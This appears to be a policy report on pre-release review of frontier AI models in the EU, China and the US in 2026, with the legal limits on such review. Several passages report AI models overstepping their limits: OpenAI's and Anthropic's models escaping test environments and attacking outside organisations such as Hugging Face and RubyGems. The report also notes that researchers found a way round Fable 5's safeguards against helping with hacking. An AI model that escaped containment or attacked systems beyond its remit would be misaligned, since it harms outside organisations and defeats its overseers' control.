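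The Code sets incident-reporting deadlines by type of harm, counted from when a signatory learns of its model's involvement. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which KQED concluded OpenAI did not have to report in California, fits the five-day category fairly well.

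A company may fail to submit a report even when the Act sets a deadline. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, and OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required. The Commission has acknowledged that the report is missing, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

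The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. Developers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales, which is $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

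The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to source code, weights and host computers when it evaluates a model, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning the evaluators' questions and preparing the model for them.

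The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if a risk of serious damage makes the matter urgent and it has found an apparent breach of the Act. It cannot stop a launch simply to get more time to read the report, though the CFTC's staff can stop a change to an exchange's rules for that reason.

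If notified in January, the Commission would have almost five months to prepare for the June release in the example, but it needs staff who can use that time. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this far too few. Getting access to a model can also be slow. The Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, and an EU official admitted that US export controls could cause the same problem again.

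The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one asking developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

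The Commission began talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations before its powers took effect, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

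On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or possibly in January. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, each company will have at least 21 days to respond.

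### Does the Act cover testing?

Both companies' models were in testing when they attacked outside systems. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) excludes models at that stage from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and so leave Europeans "unprotected". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is not yet on the market.

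The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares that the duty to manage risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

Article 52 gives the Commission's view some support, because it can require notice before training starts, which would make little sense if the law did not apply to models until release. Recital 112 also supports this view. The opposing argument is that lawmakers may have wanted early warning of a model without regulating the laboratory, and that an exemption as plainly worded as Article 2(8) must have some effect.

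The exemption for work before release would be a weaker defence if any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe. The people who spoke to Bloomberg also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a Code that covers development before release, so the Commission can ask whether they followed it. That argument would be harder to use against a company that had not signed.

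Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as "placed on the market" if it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased model to run its public chatbot might therefore have already placed that model on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the term means.

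### China's filing for public services

China regulates the service rather than the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover companies that offer services generating text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

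The company applies through the CAC's office in its province, which checks the documents and passes them to the national office. The documents include the security assessment, the terms of service, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A company that only builds an app on a model another company has already filed usually needs a simpler registration with the local office.

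In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out what the assessment must test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard with similar requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

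The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It has people check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. It then repeats the check with keyword filters and with automatic classifiers.

Two further question sets, of at least 500 questions each, test when the service refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and it must refuse 95% or more of a sample of at least 300. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. Checkers must also review a sample of 4,000 pieces of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.

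The company writes the questions and could make them easy, which is presumably one reason officials also put their own questions to a service before accepting it. The review as a whole has no fixed deadline, and companies commonly allow three to six months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of services cleared the process.

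The CAC publishes the name, provider and filing number of each accepted service. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and more than 700 by the end of 2025.

Two changes around the start of 2026 affected related rules more than this process itself. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January, with a new article calling for stronger monitoring of AI risks. The CAC also consulted until 25 January on draft rules for AI companions that imitate human personalities. The draft required a security assessment when a company launched such a service, and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

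### The two systems compared

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a filing | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Offering the public a generative service that could influence opinion |
| First filing | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Before the service opens |
| Official answer needed | No | Yes, in practice |
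| Who tests the model | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office may test too | The provider, then officials |
| Main concern | Severe risks, such as weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Content, public order and individual rights |
| What the public sees | A list of models, and summaries where necessary | A list of accepted services |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 3% of annual sales, and restriction or withdrawal of the model | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

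The European Commission learns about a model earlier than Chinese regulators do, but Chinese regulators have more control over its launch. In the June example, the Commission would know about the model before training began, but the company could release it without waiting for a reply. In China the company could train the model without filing anything, but it would have to apply by about the turn of the year to be reasonably sure of launching in June. If the review overran, the company would bear the cost of the delay, as American chemical makers do.

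The two systems would also block different products. A chatbot that criticised the Chinese Communist Party would fail the Chinese test but would not breach the European rules on systemic risk. A chatbot that avoided politically sensitive content but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon should fail a European developer's risk assessment. It might still pass the Chinese test, which covers 31 risks, including terrorism and violence, but does not measure how much a model helps with such a task.

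China's fixed pass rates hold every company to the same numbers, and none can loosen its own, which is an advantage over the European approach. But the rates suit the harms China checks for. A service that gives an unacceptable answer to one sensitive question in ten may be embarrassing, but if a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten, it has no effective safeguard, because a user can ask again. A European regulator that wanted common standards would need much stricter ones, and would have to test models against repeated attempts.

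The two systems also treat published weights and internal use differently. In Europe, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. The Chinese measures cover services to the public, so a company that publishes weights without running a service may have nothing to file. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without this filing. In Europe, the status of such a model depends partly on the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic.

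## The US federal review of AI models before release in 2026

The United States has no national law like the EU's AI Act or China's Interim Measures, so a developer can release a model without filing anything with the federal government. But in 2026, federal agencies tested models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and persuaded OpenAI to launch another to only about 20 companies at first. The agencies used testing agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter and direct requests. These put very different obligations on the companies.

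### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. Under them, NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

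In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before deployment and other research. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Companies choose whether to sign, and Meta, for instance, was not among the five that did. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders could learn that CAISI had tested a model without learning what it found.

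### The ninety-day draft

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview led officials to consider a more formal review. An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By the third week of May, the White House was showing companies a voluntary version.

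Reports differ on how early that version asked companies to submit their models. Fortune (2026) described a system in which companies could submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft called for at least 90 days. Under the first description, a company could take part by submitting a model a week before launch, but under the second it would have to finish the model and then wait at least three months to release it.

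President Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had spoken to him before he put the order on hold. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

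### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. Most of this order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computer networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to design the review of new models.

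The order covers models above a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which it calls "covered frontier models". The agencies set the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models are above it after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The definition does not include training compute, revenue or any other kind of danger, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

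A developer can't apply this trigger itself, because it cannot see the benchmark. It has to ask. The voluntary framework in section 3 therefore starts with that question and lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property; and
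- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from a covered model's release to selected partners, but many news reports count them from its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, government access could start on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. Counting from the public release would move that start to 2 March, a day after the banks and hospitals had received the model. The order doesn't address developers that release a model to the public without giving it to partners first.

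Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would comply with the order. The order sets no waiting period like those for derivatives or chemicals, because it does not stop a developer from releasing a model while testing continues. It has no silence rule either, because the government has no decision to make when testing ends. Section 3 gives testers no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming.

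Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House has since cited this clause as proof that companies need no permission. But the clause covers only "this section", and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so an agency with a separate legal power to restrict a model could still use it. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not sue under the order.

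Lawyers and researchers quickly found gaps in the scheme. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters for both business and security, because a bank with early access to a model that is good at hacking can repair its own software before criminals get a similar tool. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

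### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations doing defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Department, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

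The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with hacking. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that, in its own testing, several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. The letter contained no assessment to compare with Anthropic's.

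The department cited two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers the use of both powers novel. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. The firm accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person in the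 world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the directive.

The department began to relax the controls on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in the preceding days. On 30 June, Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

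The release came with conditions. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

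Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the deal. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers access to both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. This goes further than section 3, which covers only hacking ability and does not mention safeguards. In effect, Anthropic accepted its own pre-release notification duty while the government was still restricting its best products.

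Anthropic says that American and British government testers, among others, spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The company still had to withdraw the model after three days.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the model launched on 26 June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted it to start with only a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

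About 20 companies got access on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of them, which OpenAI had not anticipated. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says, more mildly, that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The difference matters because a company that waits for the government to approve its list is asking permission, not just giving notice.

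OpenAI did not think the model was dangerous enough to justify making the arrangement a lasting practice. By its own evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI wrote that government control over access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from defenders and everyone else. The company complied with the request because it judged this the best route to a broad release within weeks.

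CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

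Both episodes happened before the agencies had to finish the benchmark and the framework. Officials chose the trusted partners for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 without a settled procedure.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

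The next day, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy at being left out. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely excluded open-source developers.

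Those developers arguably need the rules most. Suppose a start-up plans to publish the weights of a programming model in January. It cannot calculate whether the model is above the NSA's threshold. Unlike a large company that attended the August meeting, it may not know whom to ask, and it doesn't know how long an answer would take. OpenAI could expand access to GPT-5.6 in stages while the government tested it, but the start-up cannot recall its weights once it has published them.

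The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects the European Commission, which spent months seeking access to Mythos. The framework appears to have remained unpublished into early December.

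### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. CAISI has changed its name to match.) Signatories agreed to put four layers of control in place, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

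- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes an independent check; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

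The accord covers far more than section 3 of the June order, including biological risks and the training period. The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from test environments would fall within it. However, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government anything before a release. Reports go to the company's own board, but Illinois will also require developers to send the state a copy of their auditor's report.

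The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House had apparently turned from the government scrutiny it set up in June towards self-policing. Five days later Trump announced a federal task force on AI, due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

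The signatories agreed to deadlines for the accord on 3 December, when they met members of the task force. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

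Under this timetable, a company hires its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check, and the company writes those standards itself. The milestones don't include a date for a first audit or a commitment to publish one. They do give journalists and investors something to ask about in January, which the accord's original text did not.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

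The administration says the review is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. The order contains no penalty, and a developer that never contacts the NSA does not violate it. Legal commentators in Just Security also argue that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Critics on the right and left think the order created a licensing system anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argues that the order had always amounted to an involuntary approval scheme and that events had confirmed it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the president now in effect sets the standards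 that models must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public does, with no authority from Congress, no published rules and no provision for judicial review.

The government's measures differ enough that a single label doesn't fit them all:

| Measure | Could the company refuse? | Were the criteria public? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Yes, by not signing | No published test results | They continue |
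| Access under section 3 | Yes | No, the benchmark is classified | The developer's release to trusted partners |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No | A letter from the commerce secretary, after 18 days and new commitments |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Formally, yes | No | More testing, after 13 days |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes, in general terms | It continues |

The directive to Anthropic literally imposed a licence requirement. The administration did not break section 3(c), because the directive did not come from the June order, but that does little to help a company that had relied on the promise of no preclearance. It is harder to say whether the threat of another such directive makes the rest of the scheme compulsory.

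The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Reports of the White House request appeared 13 days after the directive, which fits that explanation. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models, and OpenAI wanted goodwill for a quick public launch. OpenAI would probably have cooperated to some extent anyway, but the Anthropic letter probably made it much harder to refuse a request that was stricter than it had expected.

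There seems to be no public case of a developer declining a request and releasing its model anyway, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal would lead to a licence requirement. A careful company would assume that it might, much as banks assumed that they could not ignore the FDIC's pause letters on crypto. The AI companies did get answers within three weeks, while some of the banks heard nothing for months.

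Companies have no practical way to appeal, which supports the view that the review works as licensing. The customer's lawsuit shows that people can ask a court to review an export directive, but a ruling may come too late to help. The government withdrew this directive within 18 days, while Kalshi needed about a year to overturn the CFTC's ban on its election contracts. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge because there is officially no decision to appeal. The White House denies that it grants permission, so it also avoids having to explain when it would refuse.

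Secret criteria and unexplained choices leave room for favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company had sued. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. A published standard would have made its legitimacy easier to judge.

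It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to do well or badly on it and might show attackers which abilities worry the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the timetable, the method of choosing partners or the process for contesting a designation. De Mooy, in Tech Policy Press, proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, that would at least tell developers whether they are under review.

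The two companies that the government restricted also want a clearer procedure. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process". Anthropic went further in its June statement and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Companies that object to licensing in general might still prefer a published rule with a deadline to a phone call the week before launch.

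## What the law allows a government to demand before release

Congress could turn the federal review into a statutory process, as Anthropic proposed, but the First Amendment's protection of speech would still limit what that process could demand. These limits apply because a waiting period may stop a developer from publishing, and a filing requirement forces it to write. The agency would also need to keep the filing secure. To demand a filing without a new statute, the agency would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

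### Is publishing a model a form of speech?

A *prior restraint* is an order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking until an official allows it. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. If publishing a model's weights is speech, a mandatory wait before publication may be a prior restraint.

The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption software, and posting a program on the internet generally counted as exporting it because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department replied that he needed one for the program, for instructions in plain English and for the academic paper describing the method, although it later reversed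 its decision on the paper.

Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code was different because it could control a machine, but the majority answered that a useful function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

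The court found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials asked only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied if they referred the application to the president. An applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

The judges measured these rules against safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Any restraint must last only for a short, specified time, and a court must be able to review it quickly. The censor must also go to court and prove its case, though the judges left open whether this third safeguard applied to encryption. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic had no end date, so it would probably fail the first safeguard if courts treated access to a model as speech.

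The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He quoted the trial judge in a similar case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. That trial judge had found that most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not discuss it. In 2000 another federal appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said the government could regulate what the code does if the rule passed a moderately demanding test.

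Bernstein's victory on appeal is a weak precedent. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government announced new rules before the rehearing. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* therefore treats the trial court's 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption.

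Weights are also a harder case than source code. The 1999 opinion expressly left open whether the same protection covers object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and weights resemble object code more than source code. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads from beginning to end, and most people who download them want to run the model. Still, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer may publish them for that reason. A developer that offers only hosted access has a weaker claim to protection because it is selling the use of a model, not publishing it. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights or hosted access are protected.

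Even if publishing weights is speech, the government can stop a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not try to meet that standard in Bernstein's case. For a dangerous model, irreparable damage would be fairly easy to show, because nobody can recall published weights. Direct and immediate damage would be harder to show, because someone still has to use the model to cause harm. A judge would want evidence about the particular model, and the government could get that evidence only by testing the model before release.

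### The email that replaced the licence

In January 2000 the government let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they told it where the code was. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) explains that the publisher had to email the web address to the NSA and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Although the rules required only this notice, Bernstein amended his lawsuit in 2002 to argue that even they were a prior restraint.

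In March 2021, after 21 years, BIS dropped the email requirement for most published code. It estimated that this and related changes would cut the number of emailed notices by 80%, according to JD Supra. Publishers must still email a notice for "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. The government has most reason to examine these unfamiliar methods. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* advises open-source projects to include either the code's web address or a copy of the code in the email.

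This is a useful precedent for a light notice about published weights, because an email takes almost no effort and delays nobody. But a bare notice gives the government no time to act. Requiring notice further in advance would help the government more, but it would also look more like the licensing rules that Bernstein challenged.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA had tried a voluntary approach to academic papers two decades earlier. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces the dispute to 1977, when an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society warning that papers at its symposium might break export law. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that universities would provide legal backing.

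The Patent Office also used a 1951 law to order George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent. If he had disclosed it, he could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years. The office gave no reason or end date for the order, and lifted it in June 1978 after protests.

In 1980 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. The group recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Taking part and following the advice would both be voluntary. The group had considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members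 had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record, but it does not show how many researchers never submitted their sensitive papers. The NSA itself worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Good relations did not last either. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of conference material among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics.

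Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, a reviewer that understood the subject, and few problem papers. Frontier AI has similarly few developers, and the NSA knows a lot about hacking. But the share of problem cases is very different, because the NSA objected to about one paper in 23, whereas the federal review covers only models that the agency has already found to have advanced hacking ability. The developers also have far more money at stake than the professors did.

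### Can the government make a developer write a risk report?

A rule that makes nobody wait can still conflict with the First Amendment by compelling speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use when a law forces a company to disclose information:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
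- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about what a company sells, provided they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

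In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting laws under strict scrutiny. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that the state could still require them to disclose their existing policies. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online services to assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful content. Services had to give those reports only to the Attorney General, and only on request, so private filing does not necessarily avoid strict scrutiny.

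The most important recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), in which the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws that require large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges let the state require emissions figures for a company's own operations. They treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company that matter to investors. The judges also credited studies finding that such reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

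The court reached the opposite conclusion about emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, which it considered too remote from the company's own business. It also found that the whole law on climate risk was probably unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the judges objected that companies would have to make predictive and subjective judgements. One judge dissented in part and would have blocked the emissions law too. The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals are possible.

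The table applies this reasoning to information that an AI law might require. The last column is an inference, because no appeals court has ruled on any of these items.

| What the developer must disclose | Closest part of the climate ruling | Likely result in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses and training compute | A company's own emissions | Probably lawful |
| Results of tests the developer has run | A company's own emissions | Probably lawful |
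| An estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe | Climate risk reports | Doubtful |
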